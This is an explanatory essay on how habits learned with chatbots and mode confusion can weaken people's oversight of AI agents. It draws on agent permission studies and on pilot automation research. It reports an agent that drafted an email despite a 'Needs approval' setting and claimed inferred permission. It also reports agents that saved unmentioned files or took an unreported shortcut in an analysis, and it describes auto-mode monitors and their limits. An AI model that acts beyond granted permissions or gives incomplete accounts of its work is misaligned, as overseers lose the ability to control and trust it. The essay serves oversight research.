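# How users' habits from earlier AI tools distort oversight of newer agents

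## What chatbots teach their users and what agents change

AI agents are computer systems that use tools to pursue a goal set by a person, taking many steps such as editing files, running commands, browsing websites or sending email. A chatbot answers a message and then does nothing until the next one. Both usually run on a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text, and a great many people used chatbots before they used an agent. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users and announced agents that can take on continuing responsibilities for those users.

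An AI system's overseer is the person responsible for noticing and correcting what it does, often its user. Overseers work from a mental model, meaning their working beliefs about what the system can do, is doing and will do next. With practice they also form supervision habits, which are routine ways of checking or steering a system. These habits take little thought, so a user may not notice if one that worked well with a chatbot works badly with an agent.

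In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh argue that agents change what users delegate. People have long used machines to perform tasks, but with an agent they also delegate discretion, the judgment about which procedure to follow. The language model turns the user's goal into a plan, and a layer of tools turns the plan into actions. Either step can go wrong, and Passi and Singh call the resulting difference between what the user asked for and what the agent did the "goal-plan-execution gap".

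### One email, two systems

Suppose a student wants to reply to a professor's message about a project with a question about the requirements. The student pastes the message and a few lines of meeting notes into a chatbot and asks for a reply. The student then reads the draft, changes a sentence, copies it into the mail program, fills in the address and presses send. If the student stops partway through, nothing is sent. By the end, the student has checked the work three times with little effort: when choosing what to paste, when reading the draft and when addressing the message.

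An agent with access to the mailbox and the project folder needs only an instruction. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, gave 20 computer science students nearly this task, using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine. The agent took its context from meeting notes and project files, drafted an email to a professor and sent it without a preview. This moved or removed all three of the checks that a chatbot leaves to the user. The agent chooses what to read and fills in the address, and the student can read the email only in the sent-mail folder, after it has gone to the professor. The student can still act earlier by wording the instruction carefully, limiting which folders the agent may open or requiring approval before it sends anything.

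A persistent agent keeps memory and settings between sessions, or goes on acting when the user is away. A student's agent might note that a professor likes short messages and apply the note next month. It might also find the professor's answer overnight and start on a reply. Supervision then has to cover the agent's notes as well as its messages, and what it does while the student is asleep.

### How agents ask for permission

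A setting largely determines when the user checks the agent's work. Current agents offer some or all of five options, and the email task proceeds differently under each.

| Setting | What happens before an action | The user's check on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Ask each time | The agent shows a permission prompt, a request that the user approve one action | Just before sending, if the user reads the prompt |
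| Approve a plan | The agent proposes its steps and waits for approval of the whole | Possibly before a draft exists |
| Standing rules | Software compares the action with rules that the user set earlier | When the user writes the rule, perhaps weeks before |
| Auto mode | An automated check, often a second AI model, decides whether the action may proceed | In the choice of setting and the wording of the request |
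| No checks | The agent acts at once | After the message has gone |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has all five, and they interact in ways a newcomer would not guess. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user who approves a plan also chooses the setting for the work that follows, so a single choice can accept the plan and turn off later approval prompts. A standing rule that forbids an action applies under every setting, including the one without checks. In auto mode, a second model blocks actions such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending sensitive data to outsiders, and the prompts return after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that Anthropic made auto mode the usual starting setting for interactive sessions after finding that users rejected only 3% of individual requests. A user who does nothing therefore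 delays an action under one setting and allows it under another.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) is the broadest comparison of these arrangements. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set an agent's permissions, and tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The designers of the proposed systems mostly wanted to save users effort. Six systems let people write their rules in ordinary language, and five have an AI model predict suitable rules from the request and its context. Only three rely on asking the user while the agent is working. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, which is a serious gap for agents that run for months.

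By contrast, four of the five commercial products asked the user at least some of the time: the ordinary chat versions of Claude and ChatGPT (connected to a Gmail account, which turns a chatbot into an agent), Claude Cowork, which works on desktop files, and OpenAI's Codex. The exception, ChatGPT's agent mode, had no permissions to set. Michael and Roesner tested each product with a fresh account. They granted access to a test mailbox or a folder, gave the agent tasks such as drafting and sending an email, and repeated the tasks under every available setting. They then tried to take the access back.

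Some of the labels were misleading. Claude offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each type of action. With "Needs approval" selected for creating email drafts, Claude created one without asking. The software had marked the request as needing no approval, according to the browser's log. When the researchers asked why, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July and reported it to Anthropic. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who trusted the label would have wrongly expected to be asked first. In Claude Cowork, the researchers found no way inside the app to withdraw a session's access to a folder. They could start a new session without the access, but the old session stayed in the history and could still use the folder.

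These are outside observations of closed products over a few weeks, and the products change quickly. They show what an attentive user would have encountered in mid-2026, but not how many users noticed.

### What a personal agent keeps between sessions

What OpenClaw carries over is unusually easy to see, because the agent stores much of it in plain files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) sorts these files into three groups. Capability files, or skills, are instructions and small programs that extend what the agent can do, and the programs can run on the owner's computer without the language model inspecting them. Identity files hold the agent's persona, its operating rules and a profile of its owner. The third group, knowledge, is a memory file of facts, preferences and patterns.

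OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes three files that OpenClaw loads at the start of every session. SOUL.md sets persona, tone and boundaries, AGENTS.md holds operating instructions, and USER.md describes the owner's preferences and relationships. OpenClaw also keeps a daily memory log, and *Agent workspace* recommends that the agent read today's and yesterday's logs when it starts. A shorter long-term memory file, MEMORY.md, is for private sessions, not group chats.

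Both the owner and the agent can edit any of these files, and Wang and colleagues describe how the agent does so on its own as it learns from its work. In the email example, the student's instruction is therefore only part of what shapes the reply. The rest may come from notes that the agent wrote weeks ago and the student has never opened.

Programming agents do something similar on a smaller scale. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* explains that each Claude Code session begins with an empty conversation but carries over instruction files that the user writes and notes that Claude writes for itself from the user's corrections and preferences.

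### Six habits from the chatbot

The following working list of six habits is based on a comparison of how chatbots and agents work, not on any survey or experiment on users. Some people will have none of these habits, and a few of the habits probably come as much from email and desktop software as from chatbots.

1. Judge the reply and not the actions. A chatbot's reply is everything it did, so a careful reader has supervised it completely. An agent's closing message is an account of work done elsewhere. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, researchers asked an agent to compare the speed of fruit flies with a light on and with it off, which meant averaging for each fly and then across the group. The agent used one fly as a stand-in for all of them. By chance that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers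 found the shortcut only when they reviewed the procedure. A reply can also leave things out. When the students in the study by Pochampally and colleagues asked for a two-day schedule, some discovered that OpenClaw had saved an extra file to their folder without mentioning it. Still, looking past the reply is expensive. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, 7,230 words in all, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. Someone who reads only the answer may be making a sensible economy.

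2. Assume nothing happens between messages. With a chatbot this is true by construction. OpenClaw's standard setup, by contrast, creates a job named "Proactive check" that normally runs every 30 minutes with no message from the user, as its developers describe in OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. A check that finds nothing to report can end in silence, and the agent can also record a meaningful result without sending a message. A quiet chat window is thus poor evidence that the agent has been idle.

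3. Assume each conversation starts afresh. Chatbot users learned to open a new chat when the old one had become muddled, and it worked. Chatbots with memory features had already begun to weaken this assumption. An agent with memory files breaks it outright, since the new session brings back what the agent wrote down in the old one, mistakes included. If it has wrongly noted that the professor granted an extension, a fresh session will not help. Somebody has to find the note and correct it.

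4. Assume an instruction once typed stays in force. Within one short chat it usually does, because the model rereads the whole conversation each time. If the chatbot slips, the next reply shows it and the user types the instruction again. Long agent runs outgrow the amount of text that a model can take in at once, and the software then condenses the older messages, a step known as compaction. In Claude Code's auto mode, the checking model treats a typed "don't push" (do not upload the code) as a reason to block that action, but it rereads the instruction from the conversation at every check. Compaction can remove it. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a standing rule instead. Instructions in files have limits too: by default OpenClaw cuts most workspace files off at 20,000 characters when it loads them. With an agent, the first sign of a lost instruction may be the forbidden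 action.

5. Stop the system by typing or closing the window. A chatbot that has finished its reply has nothing left to stop, and interrupting it midway costs half a paragraph. OpenClaw does abort a run when it receives certain words or phrases as a message on their own, among them "stop", "halt" and "please stop", which its developers list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*. Other messages merely steer the run under way. The student who types "wait, that's the wrong professor" has sent a steering message, and under the default described in OpenClaw's *Command queue* it can reach the model only after the current round of tool actions has finished. If sending the email was one of those actions, the correction comes too late. Programs that the agent has started in the background need a separate command to end them. Closing the window does even less. OpenClaw runs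 on the owner's machine and uses apps such as Telegram only to exchange messages, so quitting the app leaves the agent running. People may well have learned this expectation from ordinary desktop programs, many of which do quit when their window closes.

6. Treat the same-looking chat box as the same system. For years one box meant one kind of behaviour, and users had no reason to ask what stood behind it. By mid-2026 that had changed. In ChatGPT's chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that a permission covered. Agent mode, which users started from a menu or by typing "/agent" into the same box, opened Gmail without any such approval. OpenAI had told users that agent mode would pause for confirmation "when needed", which left the timing of the pause to the agent. That product is gone: OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* now directs people to a successor, ChatGPT Work. But the shared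 surface remains. On December 2, 2026 the company extended "dots", assistants that take on standing tasks and look for ways to help before the user asks, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide, as it announced in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. The original pitch, in the summary by Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, was that ChatGPT could keep working after the user had closed the app. The app that taught many of its users to expect an answer and then nothing now also holds an agent that watches their internet bill.

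## Why an old habit might carry over: theories of transfer and mode error

Psychologists have studied for more than a century how learning one task affects performance on the next, an effect they call transfer of training. Transfer is positive when the earlier learning helps, and negative when it makes performance on the new task worse than it would have been without that learning. A chatbot user who supervises an agent poorly therefore shows negative transfer only if they would have supervised it better without the chatbot experience.

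### Same cue, different response

In 1949 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed considering the similarity of two tasks' cues separately from the similarity of their responses. He was trying to resolve a paradox. Textbooks held that the more similar two tasks are, the more they interfere with each other, yet earlier attempts help most when someone practises a single task, which amounts to doing nearly identical tasks in a row.

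Much of the evidence came from people memorising pairs of nonsense syllables. Suppose someone has learned to answer "kiv" on seeing "req". This makes it easier to learn the same answer to a new cue, such as "reb", and the closer the new cue is to the old one, the more it helps. But it interferes with learning a different answer, such as "vor", to the original cue. The interference is weaker if the new answer resembles the old one, and the earlier learning can even help if the two are almost identical, as with "kib". When the new cue has nothing in common with the old one, the earlier learning makes almost no difference, whatever the answers.

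Osgood combined these results in a surface, with cue similarity along one side, response similarity along the other, and help or interference as the height. On this surface, interference is greatest at the lowest point, where the cue is identical and the new response is the direct opposite of the old one. Osgood acknowledged that this part of the surface was partly hypothetical.

Later experiments showed that learning a new response to an old cue does not always cause trouble. In the typical design, people first learned arbitrary names for signals, such as "cow" for a red light and "horse" for a green one, and then learned to move a lever up for red and down for green. Most of these studies found that the naming helped, apparently because it taught people to tell the signals apart. An old response causes trouble only if it would displace the new one, and saying "cow" does not compete with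 moving a lever.

Interference can also occur when earlier practice improves overall performance. Siipola reported in 1941 that people who had practised one code-substitution task did slightly better on another, but often gave old answers by mistake. Similarly, a chatbot user could supervise an agent better overall than a beginner and still use the wrong command out of habit.

Osgood's account gives the following predictions for the six habits. They involve some judgment, because nobody has measured how similar these cues and responses are. Osgood saw the same difficulty outside the laboratory, and asked where exactly the similarities lie when a student takes French and Spanish at the same time.

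| Habit | Cue | Old response | Response now needed | Predicted interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the reply | A finished reply | Read it and decide | Read it, then look at the files and sent messages | Low to moderate: the old response is part of the new one |
| 2. Nothing happens between messages | A quiet chat window | Ignore it | Check the agent's log or schedule | Highest: same cue, opposite response |
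| 3. Each conversation starts afresh | A muddled conversation | Open a new chat | Find and correct the saved note | High: same cue, different response |
| 4. Instructions stay in force | An instruction just typed | Move on | Write a standing rule as well | Moderate: one step more |
| 5. Typing or closing the window stops it | The system doing the wrong thing | Type a correction, or close the window | Send a recognised stop command, then end any background programs | Low for typing, high for closing the window |
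| 6. Same box, same system | The familiar chat box | Start typing | Check the setting, then type | Moderate: one step more |

The second row may be too strong. The experiments behind Osgood's account presented people with a stimulus, such as a syllable, a shape or a tone. A quiet window doesn't provide one, and a user who never thinks about the agent overnight may simply have no reason to.

A habit can also be risky even when it interferes little with learning the new response. Osgood's account predicts that people will easily learn to type "stop" instead of "wait", because the two acts are almost the same. But only "stop" aborts an OpenClaw run, so one slip could still let the email go out.

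### Mode errors, from text editors to airliners

Osgood's account deals with two tasks done one after the other. Someone who uses a chatbot and an agent in the same app has a different problem, because the app reacts to the same input in several ways, depending on its state. Designers call such a state a mode. In each mode, an input, or the lack of one, has a particular meaning.

The idea of a mode error came from text editors. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) describes editors with one mode for entering text and another for giving commands. In one experimental editor, a person who tried to insert the word "edit" while in command mode destroyed the whole manuscript, and then the ability to undo the damage. The person's intention was sensible, and typing the word would have been correct in text mode.

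Behind Human Error's *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats a mode error as a joint breakdown in which the user loses track of the device's state and the device interprets the same input differently depending on that state. The interface designer Jef Raskin's definition of a mode also includes the user's attention. As DePaul University's *Modes* gives it, an interface is modal for a given gesture if its response depends on its current state and the user's attention is not on that state.

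Mode confusion is a looser term. Bredereke and Lankenau (2002), in *A Rigorous View of Mode Confusion*, noted that researchers used it with surprisingly different meanings. In Bredereke and Lankenau's *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions*, it occurs when the behaviour a user observes is out of step with the user's mental model. This definition works less well for an agent that acts overnight, since the user may observe nothing. For agents, it is more useful to define mode confusion as a mistaken belief about which mode a system is in or what that mode does, and mode error as acting on that belief.

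The early text editors changed mode only when the user told them to. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, argued that this was no longer true of automated cockpits. An airliner's flight management system can change mode with no input from the pilot at that moment, either when the aircraft reaches a programmed altitude or to keep it out of an unsafe configuration. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by failing to intervene, whereas a confused text-editor user had to act before anything went wrong. Sarter and Woods added these errors of omission to the older errors of commission.

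Their main example is the 1990 crash at Bangalore. The aircraft had come within 200 feet of its target altitude, which put the automation into a new phase without any action by the crew. The pilot then selected a lower altitude. In that phase, the selection also triggered a descent mode that ignored the programmed altitude limits and let the engines go to idle. The crew discovered the mode change ten seconds before impact. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know how close the aircraft was to its target and so had no reason to expect the mode to change.

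### Not knowing the mode, and not knowing what it does

Mode confusion comes only partly from the inaccurate mental models to which Bishop, Harrington and colleagues (2023) trace it in *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion*. An incident that Andre and Degani (1997) report in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* shows this. Degani set a car's cruise control to 40 miles per hour in slow traffic on a rainy night. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at about 60 for some ten miles. On the exit ramp, Degani lifted off the pedal, expecting the car to coast. When the speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again and the car lurched into an empty intersection.

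Degani knew how cruise control worked but had forgotten that it was engaged, and nothing in the car showed it. The switches looked the same whether the system was on or waiting to resume a set speed. Andre and Degani conclude that even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not have predicted what the car would do without remembering having set it.

In the opposite failure, a user knows the situation but doesn't understand the machine. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe gave airline pilots written descriptions of events in which working automation had done something unexpected, and asked them why it had happened. The pilots didn't have to watch a display or remember a setting. The share whose explanations were all acceptable ranged from 83% for the simplest event to 21% for a descent that missed its altitude restrictions.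 Flying experience and the source of the pilots' automation training made no significant difference. The simplest event had a close parallel in manual flying, whereas the hardest depended on calculations inside the flight computer.

Each problem needs a different remedy. If someone has switched an agent to auto mode and the user still thinks it will ask before sending, the user needs a clearer display. A user who can see that auto mode is on, but thinks it shows every draft to a person, needs an explanation of what the mode does. A user of the Claude setting that Michael and Roesner found to be mislabelled needs neither, because the label was wrong and only the developer could fix it.

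### Which parts of an agent count as modes

The permission setting is clearly a mode, since it determines whether a request for an email leads to an approval prompt or a sent message. Whether the agent is busy is also a mode, because a typed sentence starts a task when the agent is idle and steers the current task when it is not. When a scheduled job is on, a quiet window no longer suggests that the agent is idle. Whether the same text box leads to a chatbot or an agent is a mode too, perhaps the most important one for people who learned on the chatbot.

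Memory files fit the idea of a mode less well. A note that the professor likes short messages changes what the agent writes, but such notes have no fixed list of states that a display could show or a user could memorise. It makes more sense to treat them as an influence on the agent's behaviour in every mode.

The comparison with a cockpit weakens here. Engineers specified each of an airliner's many modes, and a pilot could in principle learn all the rules for moving between them. An agent has only a few settings, and within any one of them its behaviour varies with the wording of the request, the notes it has loaded and what the language model generates. Users can learn the firm limits, such as a rule that forbids sending email, but no manual could list everything the agent might do within them.

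The contrast is smaller for the user than for the engineer. Mauro and colleagues described one event in which an aircraft failed to join the new approach after a late change of runway. Whether this happens depends on when the pilot makes the change and on how the computer stores the route, which the pilot cannot easily see. A machine that follows fixed rules can therefore look as erratic as one that does not. Agents also have an advantage over autopilots because the user can ask them what they are doing, though the answer may be wrong.

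### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a student who knows chatbots well gives an agent a vague instruction, and the agent emails the professor a wrong date. At least three things could have gone wrong on the student's side.

The student may have wrongly expected to see a draft first, which is mode confusion. Or the student may have known that the agent sends at once but typed the vague instruction out of habit, having always started emails with a chatbot that way. Or the student may have known this and thought about it, but decided that the agent was reliable because the chatbot's drafts had been good. This is misplaced trust, a wrong estimate of how often the system fails.

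The second case, an automatic response that persists despite a correct belief, is what Norman calls a capture error: "Pass too near a well-formed habit and it will capture your behavior." In Norman's example, a driver means to stop at the fish store, a slight detour from the usual way home, but is thinking of something else at the turn and arrives home without the fish. Telling the driver where the store is would not help, because the driver already knows.

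The cause of a slip is seldom clear from a single incident. Norman examined about 1,000 slips, roughly 200 from a personal collection and the rest from other researchers and accident reports, and concluded that most have several causes. In one example, a person picked up a ringing telephone and bellowed "Come in". Norman classed this as a mode error because the response suited a different situation, but added that it could equally be a capture error.

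Seeing how the errors respond to explanation is more informative. A false belief about how the agent works should disappear quickly once someone corrects it, while an automatic response should last longer, especially when the user is busy. Sarter and Woods saw something in between in a simulator study of 20 airline pilots. During an aborted takeoff, 65% were unaware that the automatic throttle was in control and so did not disconnect it, yet a few of these pilots could describe the setting correctly afterwards. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning knowledge that the pilots had but did not use when they needed it. Misplaced trust may also persist after an explanation of the modes, because the student in the third case was not wrong about the modes but lacked information about how often the agent gets dates wrong.

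Practice also affects each cause differently. It can correct a false belief only if the user notices the mistakes, and an agent's mistakes are often in a folder that the user never opens. The pilots questioned by Mauro and colleagues averaged thousands of hours in automated aircraft, but the more experienced ones did not explain the automation's behaviour any better. An automatic response should weaken slowly as the user repeats the new one, but many people use a chatbot and an agent on the same day, so they keep practising the old response too. Trust depends on the results the user sees, so a long run of emails without visible errors will raise it whether or not the agent is reliable.

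### Habituation and saving effort

Two further explanations for poor supervision have nothing to do with what people learned on chatbots.

Habituation, a weakening response to a signal that is repeated often and seldom matters, is easy to mistake for a habit carried over from an earlier tool. A user may read the first permission prompts carefully and then approve the fiftieth without looking. UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020) gives the example of someone who closes a document after an hour's editing and, when a box asks whether to close it without saving, clicks "Yes" without thinking. UXmatters classes this as a capture slip, in which a better-learned sequence of actions takes over. It could just as well be habituation if the person has dismissed hundreds of such boxes that did not matter.

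The other explanation is that users are reasonably saving effort. Checking takes time, and if the agent is usually right and its mistakes are easy to fix, a sensible person will check less. To an observer, this looks like neglect. Anthropic's finding that users rejected only 3% of individual requests is consistent with habituation, but also with users reading every prompt and rarely finding anything wrong.

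The five explanations lead to different predictions. The predictions below follow from the definitions and theory above, but nobody has tested them together on users of agents.

| Explanation | Telling the user how the agent differs | Practice with the agent | Passing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Errors fall at once | Helps only if mistakes are visible | The belief lasts until something contradicts it |
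| Automatic response | Errors continue, mostly when the user is busy | Errors fall slowly | Fades if the user gives up the chatbot, but may return under pressure |
| Misplaced trust | Little change, unless the user also learns how often the agent fails | Trust follows the results that the user sees | Trust persists without new evidence |
| Habituation | Little lasting change; a prompt that looks different works better | Attention falls with each routine prompt | Attention recovers after a break from prompts |
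| Saving effort | Changes only if the news alters the costs or the risk | Checking settles at the level that seems worthwhile | Checking changes when the stakes or the costs do |

Timing is the most useful way to distinguish old chatbot habits from habituation to the agent's prompts. An old habit should weaken oversight in the first session, before the user has seen enough prompts for habituation to start.

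### Why experience might help instead

Chatbot experience may well make people better at supervising agents. Edward Thorndike, one of the first to study transfer experimentally, argued that practice on one task changes another only as far as the two share elements. Chatbots and agents share many elements. Someone who has used a chatbot for two years has learned to give context, phrase requests precisely and expect confident mistakes, all of which applies directly to an agent. Osgood's account also supports this, since it predicts that practice helps wherever a similar cue still calls for the same response.

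Sarter and Woods found that pilots with more experience of automated cockpits were better at choosing the right mode for the circumstances, while those with less tended to rely on one mode for nearly everything. This shows that people learn to manage modes. But the pilots' experience was with the kind of automation they were flying, not with an older kind that worked differently, so the finding provides little evidence about what people carry over from a simpler machine.

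The most likely result is that chatbot users would do better than newcomers on most of the work but worse on a few points, such as looking for saved notes or stopping a run. An average over all tasks could then show a benefit and hide these problems.

### A test that could tell them apart

Comparing heavy chatbot users with light ones would not settle the question. Heavy users may be more technical or more confident, or may give the agent harder work. Chatbots are now so common that people who have never tried one are probably unusual in other ways too.

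Researchers could instead create the habit in an experiment, by randomly assigning people either to practise with an invented assistant that stops after every reply or to spend the same time on an unrelated task. Everyone would then supervise an agent in a window that looks like the assistant's. The response learned on the assistant would be correct in some tasks and wrong in others. If negative transfer is the cause, the people who practised with the assistant should do worse than the others where that response is wrong, starting with the first such task, and as well or better where it is correct. If habituation is the cause, both groups should start out alike and get worse as routine prompts accumulate. If people are saving effort, both groups should check more when mistakes have worse consequences or checking becomes easier.

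The same experiment could also separate the three causes. Half of the people who practised with the assistant would read a short explanation of how the agent differs and answer questions to show that they understood it. If their errors vanished, the cause was a false belief. If they could state the rule but still broke it, mostly while doing something else, the cause was an automatic response. If neither happened, the researchers could show them the agent's record of mistakes and see whether that changed how much they checked.

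An afternoon with an invented assistant builds a weaker habit than years of daily use, so a null result would not rule out interference from older, stronger habits.

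## Studies of pilots and drivers given a changed machine

For decades, airlines and carmakers have unintentionally run a rough version of that experiment. They put people with long experience of one machine in charge of another that looks much the same but does more on its own. Researchers have recorded what these people misunderstand and do wrong, and their work is the closest evidence from outside AI to a chatbot user's first weeks with an agent. Hardly any of the studies included people without the earlier experience, so an experienced pilot's mistake in a new cockpit could come from an old habit or from the ordinary confusion of a beginner.

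### Pilots new to the automated cockpit

In the 1980s airlines began to buy aircraft with a "glass cockpit", in which screens replaced most of the dials and a flight management system could fly a programmed route. The pilot types in the route, or sets a single target such as an altitude on a panel, then selects a mode in which the system follows the route or flies to the target. Sarter and Woods studied pilots of one such aircraft, the Boeing 737-300. They sent a questionnaire and watched crews in training before running the simulator study of 20 pilots.

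The questionnaire went to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45% said it had modes and features they did not understand. Pilots who had already flown another glass cockpit reported both problems less often. Of the 104 with no earlier glass-cockpit experience, 72% said they were still being surprised and 54% said they did not understand some of the modes. Of the 19 with that experience, 42% said they were still being surprised and 11% said they did not understand some of the modes.

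The results are equally consistent with old habits getting in the way and with a simpler explanation, in which experience on a similar machine helped and experience on a conventional one neither helped nor hurt. Every pilot had flown something before, so the survey couldn't show how someone without cockpit habits would respond to the same system. Only nineteen pilots took part, and most of those who received the questionnaire never returned it.

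Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews in 15 training sessions. Pilots mastered the basics quickly, and after the first three sessions they had almost no trouble entering data in the right format or finding the right page. But gaps in their understanding of the system as a whole, such as when it would change mode by itself, persisted to the end of the course. Pilots coming from conventional aircraft had the most difficulty. When paired with a colleague who had glass-cockpit experience, they sometimes held back questions to avoid slowing the session.

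Of the 20 pilots in the simulator study, 14 had flown glass cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and the other six were finishing their training. Few had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but they did far worse in unusual situations. In the aborted takeoff, most did not realise that the automatic throttle was in control, and 16 of the 20 described pulling the throttles back, reversing the engines and braking by hand. That answer would have been right with the automatic throttle switched off, so it may be an old response that no longer suited the aircraft. But a pilot who had flown only glass cockpits could have the same gap in knowledge.

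The pilots also answered a question about how to leave the mode that guides the aircraft down to the runway. Only three could name all three ways of leaving it once the aircraft had locked on to the landing signals, and seven knew none. Six thought, reasonably but wrongly, that pressing the mode's button a second time would turn it off. If air traffic control had ordered one of them to turn away from another aircraft, that pilot would have lost time discovering the mistake. The student who types "wait" to an agent about to send an email has made the same kind of guess.

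Practice did remove some errors. Five of the six pilots in training at least once entered a new target and then forgot to select the mode that would act on it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. But experience did not make pilots aware of everything they still didn't know. Sarter and Woods found more and worse problems in the simulator than the questionnaires had led them to expect, and one comment afterwards was "I never knew that I did not know this." Surveys that ask people how well they understand an automated system, including surveys of agent users, probably underestimate the problem.

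### Aircraft that are almost the same

Osgood's account predicts the most interference when the cue stays the same but the response has to change. Pilots face something close to this when their airline flies several versions of one aircraft.

While Sarter and Woods were collecting their questionnaires, the airline was using three slightly different versions of the flight management software. Pilots sent in 54 reports of the computer rejecting what they typed because of a difference between versions, and only the vertical navigation modes drew more reports. Typically, a pilot tried to enter a new altitude limit during the approach, using a format that one version required but another didn't accept. The computer displayed "Invalid Entry" without showing the correct format. This often happened when the pilots were short of time, and in some cases it contributed to the aircraft breaking an altitude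 limit.

A habit from one version could explain many of these reports. Pilots may also not have known which version was on board, which would make these cases of mode confusion. Either way, the pilots saw the rejection at once. Agent users lack that advantage, because an agent accepts almost any sentence and will usually start working on an instruction that suited a chatbot.

Berman and Dismukes (2010) describe what looks like a true slip of habit. On one of the 60 airline flights they observed, the crew worked for an airline with a mixed fleet of 737s. In a few of its aircraft, the first officer had to set the pressurisation system to flight mode after starting the engines. On this flight the first officer left out that step, and neither pilot noticed the wrong setting. Berman and Dismukes suggest that the first officer may have reverted to the procedure for the more common aircraft. A person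 who talks to a chatbot all day and runs an agent once a week is in a similar position, because they practise their chatbot habits far more often than the steps an agent requires.

This is a single case, though, so the "perhaps" is warranted. Berman and Dismukes recorded 899 deviations from procedure on the 60 flights, between one and 38 per flight. Trained crews regularly leave out steps, mostly without a habit from another aircraft to explain it.

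### Surprises that need no old habit

The most serious alternative to the carry-over explanation comes from the same research group. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, drew together a decade of work on cases where automation surprises a crew by what it does or fails to do. They concluded that the risk of surprise is greatest when the system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, its users have gaps in their mental models, and it gives them weak feedback about what it is doing and will do next.

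None of these conditions requires the user to have learned on an older machine. An agent meets all of them if it starts work at three in the morning, follows rules its owner has never read and reports only what it rates as important. Such an agent would surprise even a person who had never used a chatbot. To blame chatbot habits for the surprise, a researcher would have to show that chatbot users are surprised more often than other people.

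Woods and Sarter also report that crews mostly notice the automation is set up wrongly when the aircraft flies through the altitude at which it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays. By then there may be little time to recover. One pilot told them that "changes can always sneak in unless you stare at it." Watching the display is part of a pilot's job, whereas the student with the email agent has less incentive to look and may learn of a mistake only from the professor's reply.

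Later research found that mode errors and surprises still occurred among pilots of the Airbus A320, whose automation has more autonomy and authority than that of earlier glass cockpits. These pilots seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all, possibly because the system did more by itself. If the same happens with agents, their overseers' typical mistake will be failing to act, which is harder to see in a record than a wrong command.

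Sarter and Woods built their simulated flight to expose weak points, so its failure rates show how pilots cope with hard cases but very little about how often those cases arise in ordinary flying. In *Automation surprise*, a survey of a representative sample of 200 Dutch airline pilots, the average pilot reported about three surprises a year. Fewer than one in ten of the cases reviewed put the aircraft into an undesired state. Woods and Sarter write that pilots can usually make up for awkward automation with their expertise, helped by local workarounds and rules about which functions to avoid. Agent users may develop similar workarounds and rules, but few have had time to do so.

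There is also evidence that people's attitudes to a new machine come from sources other than their experience with the old one. *A Longitudinal Study of Automation Skill Acquisition in the Airbus A320 Aircraft* reports that pilots' attitudes to automation were stable over time and depended only slightly on how much automation they had used. Their attitudes were more closely tied to a network of beliefs among pilots. A chatbot user's trust in agents could likewise come from colleagues or the news more than from their own experience of chatbots.

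### The Boeing 737 MAX

Most of the pilots described so far knew they had moved to a different machine, but Boeing added a powerful automatic function to the 737 MAX without telling the crews.

Boeing sold the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly after a short computer-based course. A 2020 report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure described a contract under which Boeing would owe Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the pilots needed simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and Boeing did not cover it in the crews' training or explain it in their manuals.

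On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly set off MCAS on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board. A similar false reading preceded the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on March 10, 2019, which killed 157.

One design change fits negative transfer closely. On the previous 737, a pilot who pulled back on the control column cut off any electric command that was moving the tail to push the nose down. Boeing designed the new model so that this cut-off did not work while MCAS was operating. When pilots met the familiar cue of the nose dropping against their wishes, the familiar response of pulling back no longer cut off the command. The 2019 final report on the Lion Air crash by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee listed the lack of guidance on MCAS among the contributing factors and found that it made a proper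 response more difficult.

Other facts weigh against habit as the explanation. The evening before the crash, a different crew met the same fault in the same aircraft. They had a third pilot helping in the cockpit, and they switched off electric power to the tail and landed safely. This step came from a checklist 737 pilots already had, so here the old training saved the flight. The Ethiopian crew flew after Boeing and the US regulator had told airlines about the danger. They also switched off the power but could not move the tail by hand. They later switched the power back on, and MCAS acted again.

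The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) also found that Boeing's tests of the system did not reproduce the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off at the same moment. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise what was happening and apply the existing checklist. The crews were dealing with a dangerous design and many warnings at once, and no investigator could separate the effect of an old habit from that of everything else in the cockpit.

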